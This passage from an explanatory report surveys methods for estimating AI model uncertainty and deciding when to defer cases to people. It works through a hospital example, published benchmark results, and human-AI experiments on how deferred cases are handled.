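| Kidney disease | 12 of 20 | 0.38 to 0.78 | defer |

All three counts are correct, but they lead to three different decisions about the same question, so the estimate depends partly on which type the hospital chooses. A narrower type that combines all three features would fit the question best, but the record might contain only two or three such cases. The hospital should also choose its types before it looks at the results, so that chance patterns in the results don't influence the choice.

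Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, avoid named types by comparing each question with its own set of similar past questions. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect questions typical of the task, the model's answers, and a judgement of whether each answer is correct. Split them into a reference set and a training set.
2. Convert each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that places questions with similar meanings close together.
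3. For each training question, find the 20 closest reference questions, and note which of them the model answered correctly and how close each one is.
4. Add existing uncertainty scores, such as the model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be right.
5. Train a simple classifier to predict from all these numbers whether the answer is correct.

For a new question, the classifier returns a probability that the answer is correct. The hospital can compare this probability with the pharmacist's accuracy on similar questions. The method can work using only visible answers.

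Mbacke and colleagues tested it on three sizes of GPT-4.1 and four sets of questions. They measured how often a correct answer scored higher than an incorrect one; a rate of 0.5 is no better than chance. These are the results for the largest model. The sampling scores compare repeated answers to the same question.

| Questions | Model's stated confidence | Best sampling score | Trained classifier |
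|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.743 | 0.645 | 0.770 |
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 0.715 | 0.709 | 0.774 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 0.895 | 0.653 | 0.911 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.632 | 0.769 | 0.782 |

The classifier gave the best ranking in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. On SimpleQA, it also reduced the average gap between the largest model's confidence and its accuracy from 33 percentage points to 4.

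The record of similar questions seems to account for only a small part of the improvement in ranking. When Mbacke and colleagues removed the sampling scores and kept the stated confidence and the 20 neighbours, the average improvement over stated confidence alone fell from 0.072 to 0.015. The neighbours improved calibration more on SimpleQA, where this reduced version had a gap of 9 points. Rescaling the stated confidence left a gap of 18 points there, though on the other sets it often did as well as the classifier.

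The method needs a new set of judged answers for each task, and the 20 nearest questions may not closely resemble the new one. It also estimates the total chance of an error, so unlike the tree method of Melo and colleagues, it does not distinguish errors on questions that nobody could answer from errors caused by gaps in the model's knowledge.

After the supplier updates the language model, the hospital needs a new set of judged answers, but the trained classifier may still be useful. *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access* (2024) describes an earlier method of this kind and reports that a confidence model built for one language model also worked well on other language models' answers.

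### Asking the same question repeatedly

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the hospital can ask the same question ten times and see how much the answers vary. Comparing exact wording would exaggerate the variation, because "40 mg a day" and "no more than 40 milligrams daily" mean the same thing. The usual method therefore groups the answers by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups, which is called semantic entropy.

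Suppose seven answers give a maximum of 40 mg, two give 20 mg and one gives 80 mg, and all ten are worded differently. The entropy is 3.32 bits if we treat every wording as a separate answer, and 1.16 bits if we group the answers by meaning.

This method misses a mistake the model makes every time. If most of its training text predates a change in the recommended dose, the model may give the old dose in all ten answers. The entropy is 0, just as it would be for ten correct answers. Asking a hundred more times would not help, because more samples only give a more precise estimate of how often the model produces each answer.

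The method can also raise false alarms. A request to summarise a patient's history has many good answers, so the samples may differ in meaning even when all are acceptable.

### Comparing the answers of different models

To catch repeated mistakes, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare a model's answers with those of other models. Let S_self be the average similarity in meaning between the model's own answers, and S_cross the average similarity between its answers and the other models'. Both run from 0 to 1 in the examples below. Then

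self-disagreement = 1 − S_self

extra disagreement with other models = S_self − S_cross

total = 1 − S_cross

S_self cancels when we add the two parts, so the total is the average disagreement with the other models. Hamidieh and colleagues call the parts aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, but those labels are looser than the definitions used so far. When a model gives a different date each time, its answers may disagree because of ignorance that more training could remove.

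The following examples count two answers as having a similarity of 1 if they mean the same and 0 otherwise.

| Model's answers | Other models' answers | Self-disagreement | Extra disagreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong answer | One in four agrees | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Always the same wrong answer | All agree | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always the same right answer | One in four agrees | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
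| Half one answer, half another | The same mixture | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The method is designed to catch the case in the top row. In the second row, every model gives the same wrong answer, and the method fails as an ensemble would. The right answer in the third row scores as high as the wrong answer in the top row because the other models lack the information this model has.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models from different developers (Gemma, Granite, Llama, Mistral and Qwen), each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used ten tasks, made up of seven question sets plus school mathematics, translation from German and news summaries, and had a larger Llama model judge which answers were correct. Both methods used ten answers per question, with one taking all ten from a single model and the other taking two from each of the five.

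In every task, the total ranked right and wrong answers better on average than self-disagreement did. The largest gains in the ranking measure were 0.15 on HotpotQA (questions that require facts from several documents), 0.14 on conversational questions, and 0.13 on translation. There was little gain on mathematics or on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. In a separate test on SimpleQA, the measure rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is still not much better than chance.

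The gain for deferral depends on coverage. When the models answered the 80% of HotpotQA questions with the lowest scores, accuracy was 69.2% with the total and 66.2% with self-disagreement. On TruthfulQA, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 73.0%. Averaged over all levels of coverage, the error rate on HotpotQA fell from 30% to 21%, so the method must have helped more when the models answered fewer questions.

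Hamidieh and colleagues found that the extra disagreement revealed by consulting other models separated right from wrong answers best when a model's disagreement with itself was low. Even among the most self-consistent 5% of answers, the wrong ones had clearly higher disagreement with other models. A hospital that saved money by consulting other models only when its model disagreed with itself would therefore miss the mistakes the comparison was meant to find.

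In MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, Hamidieh says that choosing comparison models from different companies worked better than more complex approaches. Even those models may have learned the same errors from similar text. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but they measure the overlap between the models' correct answers, which does not show how often the models make the same mistake.

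The extra disagreement was a better signal on tasks where the models tended to answer the same questions correctly (a correlation of 0.72), and a worse one where an oracle that always chose the right model would have gained most (−0.72). These correlations come from only about ten tasks, but a plausible explanation is that models with different knowledge, such as one that knows medicine and one that knows law, often disagree even when one of them is right. Passing questions between such models would be especially valuable, but their disagreement would not show which one to trust.

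A hospital that runs its own model can also examine the model's internal representations. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (Bakman, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this for questions about a supplied text, such as a discharge letter. The method uses a small number of labelled examples to extract signals of whether the model is relying on the text, understanding it and answering honestly. The resulting score improved on existing methods by up to 13 points on a scale where 0 is random rejection and 100 is a perfect ordering of answers. This would help a hospital choose which answers to check, but it requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial models do not offer.

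### Deferring single steps to a larger model

An agent is a system in which a language model chooses a series of actions, such as searching a database, reading the result and filling in a form. An agent can defer a single step rather than the whole task. Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ReDAct*, where a cheap model chose most actions and an expensive one took over when the cheap model was uncertain.

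At each step, the cheap model writes out its reasoning and then names an action. The best-performing version of ReDAct measures uncertainty as

−(1/L) × Σ log p

where L is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the action and p is the probability the model gave to each one. An action of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 would score 0.40. If the score is above a threshold, the expensive model reasons about the step from scratch and chooses the action instead. The method therefore requires token probabilities, which not every supplier provides.

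One test used 400 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation where an agent might have to find an object, heat it and put it somewhere. The agent had up to 50 steps per task. In the results below, the cheap model is Qwen3-80B and the expensive one is GPT-5.2.

| Who chose the actions | Tasks completed | Calls to GPT-5.2 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B alone | 68.3% | 0 | $9.22 |
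| GPT-5.2 on random steps, Qwen3-80B on the rest | 77.0% | 1,487 | $14.15 |
| GPT-5.2 on uncertain steps, Qwen3-80B on the rest | 80.8% | 1,447 | $16.25 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 78.3% | 9,898 | about $45 |

Deferring uncertain steps matched GPT-5.2 alone for just over a third of the cost. Its 2.5-point lead over GPT-5.2 is well within the margin of error. It gained 12.5 points over Qwen3-80B alone, but random deferral gained 8.7, so most of the benefit came from occasionally calling a better model, regardless of how the steps were chosen. The remaining 3.8 points are also uncertain in this one comparison, though Piatrashyn and colleagues report that uncertainty-based deferral did better than random deferral for every pair of models they tried.

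Deferring to a larger model did not always match using that model alone. In MiniGrid, where the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal, Qwen3-80B completed 85.5% of tasks alone, 93.0% with help from GPT-5.2 on randomly chosen steps, and 95.0% with help on uncertain steps. GPT-5.2 alone completed 99.0%.

The threshold also led to fewer calls than intended. Piatrashyn and colleagues chose it from 100 runs of the cheap model alone, aiming for five calls per task, but the agent made only 3.6 in the ALFWorld test above. Each time GPT-5.2 took over, it changed the situations the cheap model faced afterwards. A hospital could correct this by choosing the threshold again with deferral switched on.

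To choose an uncertainty score, the researchers had GPT-5.2 label 2,411 of the smaller model's steps as helpful or unhelpful. A score based on the entropy of each token was best at separating helpful steps from unhelpful ones, at 0.710 on the ranking measure, compared with 0.684 for the score defined above. But the latter led to the most completed tasks overall. The score that best detects bad steps is not necessarily the best for deferral, because a bad step may not affect the outcome, or may come too late for the larger model to rescue the task.

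### From single steps to whole tasks

A record of how often each step succeeds does not determine how often an agent completes the whole task. If a task has 20 steps, each succeeds 95% of the time, and any failure ruins the task, multiplying the probabilities gives a 36% chance of success. That calculation assumes the steps fail independently. The true rate could be anywhere from 0%, if every attempt has exactly one failed step, to 95%, if the steps all fail on the same attempts. Lin and colleagues prove the general point with two steps whose success depends on the same coin toss. A confidence of one half is perfectly calibrated for each step, but the product is one quarter, while the true chance that both succeed is one half.

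The hospital should therefore record whether whole tasks succeed, and compare the results with the agent's confidence at several steps. Pooling the steps can hide overconfidence at some of them. Suppose an agent gives itself a 70% chance of success at both step 10 and step 40, but tasks that reach those steps succeed 85% and 55% of the time, respectively. With equal numbers of estimates from each step, the pooled success rate is 70%, which matches the agent's confidence even though the agent is overconfident by 15 percentage points at step 40.

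Lin and colleagues found this kind of late overconfidence when they tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. So an agent's estimate of its own progress is a weak basis for deferral unless the hospital has checked such estimates against completed tasks.

### Deferring before an irreversible step

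The best time to defer depends on what the agent can still undo. Suppose an agent prepares a medicine order that has a 20% chance of being wrong, and a wrong order costs the hospital 100 units once sent. Consulting a pharmacist costs 5 units and corrects any error. While the order is still a draft, a later check will catch 90% of errors, so the consultation saves only 2 units on average (0.2 × 0.1 × 100), less than it costs. If the agent is about to send the order and no checks remain, the consultation saves 20 units on average, and after the order is sent it saves nothing.

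The hospital should therefore use different thresholds for different steps. With these costs, consulting the pharmacist about the draft is worthwhile only if the chance of an error is above 50%, but just before the order goes out it is worthwhile above 5%. Lin and colleagues use the term "intervention advantage" for the expected benefit of intervening now rather than letting the agent continue. Two tasks with the same risk of failure can have very different intervention advantages if a mistake is still recoverable in only one of them.

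ReDAct used one threshold for every step, and in ALFWorld it called the larger model mostly late in a task. Piatrashyn and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model's uncertainty rising as an unsuccessful attempt went on. Late calls also included more history, so the 1,447 calls on uncertain steps used 4.2 million input tokens, compared with 3.2 million for the 1,487 calls on random steps. A late call may still save a task in a simulated kitchen, but an agent that has already sent a wrong order needed help earlier.

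### Retrieval, deferral or a question to the user

Deferral is only one of the things an agent can do when it is uncertain, and it may not help with the actual problem. Lin and colleagues list five sources of uncertainty and suitable responses to each:

| Source | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | An instruction has several valid readings | Ask the user |
| Missing knowledge | The model's information is out of date | Look it up or defer |
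| Unreliable tools | Search results contradict each other | Repeat the search or check another source |
| Accumulated error | An early misreading affects later steps | Go back or make a new plan |
| Other agents | Several agents agree because they share a mistake | Weigh their claims and keep dissenting views |

If a nurse asks for the current adult dose limit of a named drug, the request is clear and the answer exists. An agent that does not know the limit should look it up in the hospital's guidelines, which usually takes less effort than asking a pharmacist. If the guidelines do not cover the case, the pharmacist may still know.

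But if the nurse asks for "the usual dose" without naming the patient, neither a document nor a larger model will show whether the patient is an adult or a child, so the agent has to ask. Such ambiguity is common in ordinary questions. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) cites a finding that 56% of test questions in Natural Questions are ambiguous. It also cites a test where the best model recognised ambiguous questions only 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. That model was a version of GPT-3.5, so the figure is probably a poor guide to current models.

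An agent can test whether its uncertainty comes from an ambiguous request or from its own ignorance by writing out several interpretations of the request and answering each one repeatedly. If it always answers 500 mg for an adult and 125 mg for a child, it should ask the nurse which patient the request is about. If its answers for adults range from 250 to 1,000 mg, knowing the patient's age will not settle the dose, and the agent should look it up or defer. Lin and colleagues describe work by Hou and colleagues that uses clarified versions of a question in this way and attributes disagreement between the answers to different versions to ambiguity rather than ignorance. The test still misses a mistake that the model repeats under every interpretation.

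### Whether agents need two kinds of uncertainty

Kirchhof and colleagues argue that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty breaks down in conversation. The uncertainty about "the usual dose" seems aleatoric because it is irreducible given the nurse's words, but it also seems epistemic because the agent can remove it by asking one question. If the nurse does not know the patient's age either, the uncertainty becomes irreducible again. Kirchhof and colleagues cite Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who concluded that the labels only express which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce. Kirchhof and colleagues recommend studying unclear requests directly, along with the questions an agent should ask and the ways it can explain its remaining doubts.

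The definition used so far can cover this case, because the nurse's reply is a new input, like the blood test added to a chest X-ray. The boundary moves as the conversation continues, but at each point it still separates questions that a better model could answer from those that need more information.

Lin and colleagues keep the distinction because an unclear request and a missing fact call for different responses. They also cite Ahdritz and colleagues (2024), who found that small classifiers applied to a language model's internal representations could separate questions that nobody could answer from questions that a larger model could answer. This is direct evidence that the distinction can guide deferral, at least for someone with access to those representations. But two categories are too few for an agent, because "epistemic" does not specify whether the missing knowledge is available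 from a document, a larger model or a pharmacist.

The disagreement is narrower in practice than it appears, because Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the two terms remain useful in training, particularly for choosing which data to collect, provided researchers define them. They also accept that a number is better than a written explanation when another system, such as an automatic deferral rule, has to apply a threshold. A written explanation is more useful to the pharmacist who receives the question, since it can describe the competing answers and what would decide between them.

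## Testing a deferral rule with the people who take over

A hospital can first test a deferral rule on stored cases to see whether it selects the right ones to hand over. To find out whether the rule reduces mistakes, the hospital then has to run a trial with the people who receive the deferred cases.

### Error and regret at each level of coverage

A rule's threshold determines its coverage, so a comparison at one threshold may favour a rule that happens to do well there. Researchers therefore plot the error rate on the answered cases at every level of coverage. A regret–coverage curve instead plots average regret, which under 0/1 loss is the model's error rate minus the ideal predictor's.

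Suppose the hospital has 100 chest films of three kinds.

| Kind of film | Number | Model's error | Ideal predictor's error | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear film of an adult | 50 | 4% | 4% | 0 |
| Adult film with a faint shadow | 25 | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Film of a child | 25 | 30% | 10% | 20% |

The faint shadows are noisy but well understood. At a coverage of 75%, the hospital can defer either those films or the children's.

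| Films deferred | Error on answered films | Regret on answered films |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 5.0% |
| Faint shadows | 12.7% | 6.7% |
| Children's films | 16.0% | 0 |

A rule that keeps the films with faint shadows looks worse on the error curve, although nobody could read those films better without extra information. Keeping them doesn't make the rule look worse on the regret curve. Deferring them instead of the children's films gives a higher regret than deferring films at random, which would leave regret at 5% on average.

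The area under either curve summarises a rule in one number, but that number also depends on how good the model's predictions are. To judge the ranking alone, researchers rescale the area so that the best possible ranking scores 0 and a random ranking scores 1. If the best ranking gives an area of 0.04 and a random one gives 0.12, a rule with an area of 0.08 scores 0.5.

The error curve needs only one label per case, but the regret curve needs the true probabilities. If several people have independently labelled each film, the hospital can estimate regret under squared error as the average over films of

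(s − m)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1)

where s is the model's probability, n is the number of readings and m is the share that were positive. The subtraction corrects for the small number of readers. Without it, a model that correctly gives 0.6 would seem to have a regret of 0.048 with five readings per film. The estimate for a single film can be negative, so only the average is useful.

Franc and Paplham used a simulation, so they did not need repeated labels. In each trial, they drew a random cubic curve, generated noisy training points from it, and compared a rule based on epistemic uncertainty with one based on total uncertainty and one based only on the noise. They ran 3,000 trials for each training set size.

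The epistemic rule had the lowest area under the regret–coverage curve at every training-set size. With few training points, the rule based on total uncertainty nearly matched it, because most of the variation in uncertainty between cases was epistemic. As the training set grew, epistemic uncertainty shrank but the noise did not, so the total-uncertainty rule came to behave like the rule based only on noise.

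The epistemic rule was almost guaranteed to win, since it is optimal for this measure by the theorem and the simulation used the correct prior, noise level and type of curve for it. The near-tie on small datasets is more informative, because it suggests that a hospital with little training data may lose little by using total uncertainty, provided the noise does not vary too much between cases.

### Two common tests that measure something else

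Few datasets have repeated labels, so researchers often judge estimates of epistemic uncertainty by how well those estimates work on other tasks. In July 2026, Paplhám and colleagues argued that two of these tasks are poor substitutes for measuring regret.

One is detecting unfamiliar inputs, for example separating images like those in the training data from images in another collection. The best possible score for this is how common the input is in the unfamiliar collection divided by how common it is in the familiar one. This ratio does not depend on the labels or on the model's mistakes. A film from a new machine may have a high ratio even if the model reads it perfectly, while a common type of film that the model always misreads has a low one.

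The other task is active learning, where the uncertainty estimate determines which cases people label next for training. The best single case to label is the one that most improves the retrained model across all cases, and it may not be the one with the highest regret. Suppose one film in 10,000 is of a rare kind with a regret of 0.30, and 40% are of a common kind with a regret of 0.02. Eliminating the regret on the rare kind would lower the average error by 0.00003, compared with 0.008 for the common kind.

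Paplhám and colleagues propose testing the estimates directly with regret–coverage curves on images that many people have labelled. They ranked fourteen methods this way and compared the ranking with rankings from other tasks. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Images | Detecting unfamiliar images | Active learning | Error on answered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H (everyday photographs) | 0.18 and 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.96 |
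| Five specialist datasets (median) | 0.21 | −0.06 | 0.81 |
| APPA-REAL (ages guessed from faces) | 0.64 and 0.47 | −0.08 | 0.92 |

Where there are two figures, the first is for unfamiliar images that resemble the training data and the second is for those that differ more. The medians leave out three datasets on which the regret ranking was unstable. A method that spots unfamiliar images well may therefore be a poor choice for a hospital that wants to defer avoidable errors. The ordinary error curve is a much better substitute on most of these datasets, and it is far easier to compute.

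Even the true regret was not a good way to choose images for active learning. On the specialist datasets, it gave a median accuracy 0.2% below random choice for networks trained on all the annotators' votes, and 4.0% below for networks trained on one label per image. Standard scores such as the entropy of the network's prediction generally did better.

The error curve is a less reliable substitute when noise accounts for most of a model's error. On one set of tree images, the error and regret rankings of the methods had a correlation of only 0.25. Separate estimates of noise and ignorance should be most useful there, but current methods gained little from them. Paplhám and colleagues measured how far each method fell short of the best possible trade-offs between coverage, error and regret, on a scale where 0 is optimal and 1 is random. Combining a method's two estimates reduced this gap by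 a median of 9% compared with using the better one alone, and the gap was still 0.28.

These tests are also limited because they treat the annotators' votes as the truth and use one type of network per dataset. Their measure of regret includes every kind of avoidable error, so it does not show whether a model needs more data or a better design.

### Epistemic uncertainty about the dangerous classes

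A curve that counts all errors equally can favour a rule that misses serious disease. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, addressed this by splitting epistemic uncertainty between the classes. They ran each image through a Bayesian network 30 times, with different weights each time. The contribution of class k is

C_k = Var(p_k) / (2μ_k)

where p_k is the probability the network gives the class on one run and μ_k is its average over the runs. The formula approximates the entropy by its curvature around the average prediction, and the contributions add up to approximately the mutual information. For the earlier ensemble members that gave pneumonia probabilities of 0.95 and 0.25, the contributions are 0.102 for "pneumonia" and 0.153 for "no pneumonia". They sum to 0.255 nats, compared with an exact value of 0.293.

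Dividing by μ_k matters for rare classes. A probability that averages 0.06 cannot have a variance above 0.056, however much the runs disagree, so raw variance understates the uncertainty about rare diseases. At that average, dividing by 2μ_k multiplies the variance by about eight.

Toure and Stephens tested the method on diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. They combined three public collections, totaling 39,970 photographs, and sorted them into four grades. They called the two most severe grades "critical" because they require treatment. Their main measure was the share of critical cases, among those the network kept, that it wrongly placed in a safe grade. The table gives this share for all ten deferral policies, both averaged over all coverage levels and at 80% coverage.

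| Score used for deferral | Average | At 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Largest C_k among critical grades | 28.5% | 30.2% |
| Sum of C_k over critical grades | 32.7% | 32.1% |
| Confusion between safe and critical grades | 41.6% | 33.5% |
| Mutual information | 43.6% | 33.9% |
| Mutual information for each critical grade against the rest | 45.2% | 36.7% |
| Variance over all grades | 45.7% | 34.1% |
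| Entropy | 60.4% | 40.1% |
| Largest variance among critical grades | 60.6% | 37.9% |
| One minus the highest probability | 63.9% | 43.9% |
| Sum of variances over critical grades | 65.0% | 40.9% |

The best policy's average miss rate was about a third lower than mutual information's, but at 80% coverage the difference was only 3.7 percentage points. The policy still missed 30% of the critical cases it kept. Entropy's miss rate must have been higher at some coverage below 80%, since its average is so far above 40.1%. Deferring more images can raise the miss rate because the remaining critical cases are those the network classifies as safe with high confidence.

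The ten policies don't include a simple baseline that ranks photographs by the average probability of a critical grade, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from measuring epistemic uncertainty and how much from focusing on the critical grades.

The approximation is least accurate when a class has a low average probability and a few runs differ sharply from the rest. If 29 runs give a critical grade a probability of 0 and one gives it 0.3, C_k is about 0.15, but that grade's exact share of the mutual information is 0.034. Toure and Stephens detect such cases by comparing the size of the next term in the approximation with C_k itself:

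|third central moment of p_k| / (3 × μ_k × Var(p_k))

They treat a ratio above 0.3 as a warning, though they describe that threshold as a practical choice. In the example, the ratio is about 9. On the test images, it was below 0.3 for more than 94% of the safe cases, 82% of the less severe critical grade and 63% of the most severe one. The approximation is therefore weakest for the most severe cases, which matter most. An overestimate may not be harmful here, since even one run that disagrees with the rest could be a good reason to ask a doctor.

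With many classes, the sum of the contributions can also be much larger than the mutual information. On images in 100 classes, the sum was 1.17 times the mutual information for one Bayesian network and 1.89 times with dropout.

The best policy also depended on how the network estimated its uncertainty. With dropout, the average miss rate was 41.9% for the largest critical C_k and 19.7% for the score that measures confusion between safe and critical grades. That score is high when probability shifts between a safe grade and a critical one from one run of the network to the next. The score also had the lowest miss rate with an ensemble of five networks, at 22.3%. A hospital should therefore compare deferral policies using the network it plans to deploy, and repeat the test if it changes how the network estimates uncertainty.

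### The same rule with different radiologists

None of these tests includes the person who takes over. Suppose two radiologists could receive the deferred films from the earlier example. Radiologist A sees only the film and has an error rate 4 percentage points above the ideal predictor's on every kind of film. Radiologist B is as good as A on clear films, has a blood test that reduces the error rate on faint shadows to 10%, and is wrong on 30% of the children's films. These are the error rates over all 100 films.

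| Who decides | With radiologist A | With radiologist B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| Radiologist alone | 18.5% | 14.0% |
| Model, with faint shadows deferred | 20.5% | 12.0% |
| Model, with children's films deferred | 15.5% | 19.5% |

Deferring the faint shadows to radiologist A is worse than using either the model or the radiologist alone, even though it reduces the model's error on the films the model answers. With radiologist B, the same policy is the best of the four.

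The table also assumes that radiologists read a deferred film as they would any other. Past readings cannot test that assumption, because the radiologists who made them did not know that a model had deferred the case.

### What to tell people about a deferred case

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2022) tested whether such information changes people's accuracy. The 198 participants, recruited online, judged whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person saw 80 photographs that a model had deferred, 20 in each of four conditions. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right on exactly half of them.

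| Information shown with the photograph | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| That the model had deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56% |
| Both | about 59% |

(The lower two figures follow from averages that Bondi and colleagues report.) Telling people that the model had deferred helped, perhaps because they expected a hard case and concentrated more. Showing them the model's prediction made them less accurate.

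The prediction did harm because the same photographs tended to be difficult for both people and the model. When the model was right, most participants already agreed with it, so seeing its prediction raised their accuracy by only 5.1 points. When it was wrong, they were close to guessing, and the prediction lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points. Assuming those effects stayed the same, showing the prediction would help overall only if the model was right on more than about 63% of the deferred cases. A good deferral rule often selects cases on which the model's accuracy is lower than that.

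Participants were also more likely to follow the model when they were unsure of their own answer. This is a particular risk with deferral because the rule tends to send people difficult cases.

The experiment also shows why a person's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well they will handle deferred cases. Individual volunteers were right on 96.1% of photographs in the project's historical data, compared with 58.4% in the experiment. That gap is very large, although the figures are not directly comparable because the experiment used different people and photographs selected by the researchers.

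Bondi and colleagues do not expect the same effects in every setting. Two wildlife experts who took the same test also did better when they knew the model had deferred, but the other effects differed somewhat. The notice may also help less in a hospital where radiologists see only deferred films because, unlike the participants, they would already know that the model had deferred every image they saw.

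### Labelling uncertainty as aleatoric or epistemic

A person who receives a case could also learn whether the model's uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic. Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, studied whether people respond differently to the two kinds. Researchers in Karlsruhe and Bayreuth ran two experiments with 80 participants each. Participants estimated a house's price from four details, saw a price range from a simulated AI, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers measured reliance as

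(revised estimate − first estimate) / (centre of the AI's range − first estimate)

Someone who starts at $300,000, sees a range centred on $400,000 and revises to $350,000 has a reliance of 0.5.

In the first experiment, each participant priced 12 houses. Half learned that the AI's uncertainty came from variation in the data, and half that it came from gaps in the AI's knowledge. Both groups relied less on the AI as its range widened. The decline seemed steeper in the group told about gaps in knowledge, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

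The second experiment compared a single overall range with a version that also rated each kind of uncertainty from "very low" to "very high". Average reliance was 0.48 with the range alone and 0.45 with the separate ratings, not a significant difference, but participants who saw separate ratings rejected the advice more often when uncertainty was high. The evidence was stronger for aleatoric uncertainty (p = 0.026) than for epistemic uncertainty (p = 0.053). When both ratings were "very high", the typical participant ignored the AI completely. Holstein and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty at any level.

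So the labels did not lead people to treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently, even after a tutorial and a comprehension test. Equal caution was reasonable in the first experiment, because the centre of the AI's range was further from the true price when the range was wider, and this relationship was the same under both labels. Holstein and colleagues measured reliance but not the accuracy of the final estimates. Radiologists who see the consequences of their decisions might learn to use the distinction.

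There is better evidence that showing overall uncertainty can improve decisions. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) reports two preregistered experiments, with hypotheses and methods published in advance. In the first, 445 participants judged people's incomes, credit risk or school results from written descriptions. Participants who saw the AI's prediction with its uncertainty made better decisions than those who saw only the prediction. The second experiment found similar benefits for several ways of displaying the uncertainty.

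This does not contradict the wildlife experiment. Marusich and colleagues did not select cases based on deferral, and the AI was right on 76% to 88% of them, depending on the task. They also used the true answers to check how good the uncertainty estimates were before showing them to anyone, which a hospital cannot do for a new patient. Participants learned after each decision whether they had been right, whereas a radiologist may wait months to find out.

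### A checklist for the trial

Before it adopts a deferral rule, a hospital should check four things:

1. Compare the team's error rate with those of the model alone and the person alone, on cases assigned at random. The people in the trial should see the same notices and model outputs as they will in practice. If the true error rates are 15.5% for the team and 18.5% for the radiologist, the hospital needs about 2,500 cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.
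2. Report the results for each label, by both the predicted and the true label. The retinopathy network was right on 80% of photographs overall, a figure that does not show how many critical cases it missed.
3. Measure the workload in hours as well as in cases. Deferred films are often harder than average, so a quarter of the films may take more than a quarter of the reading time.
4. Estimate the errors among accepted cases with a random audit. When radiologist B takes the faint shadows, the team makes 12 errors per 100 films, and 9.5 of them are on films that the model answered and no radiologist would normally see.
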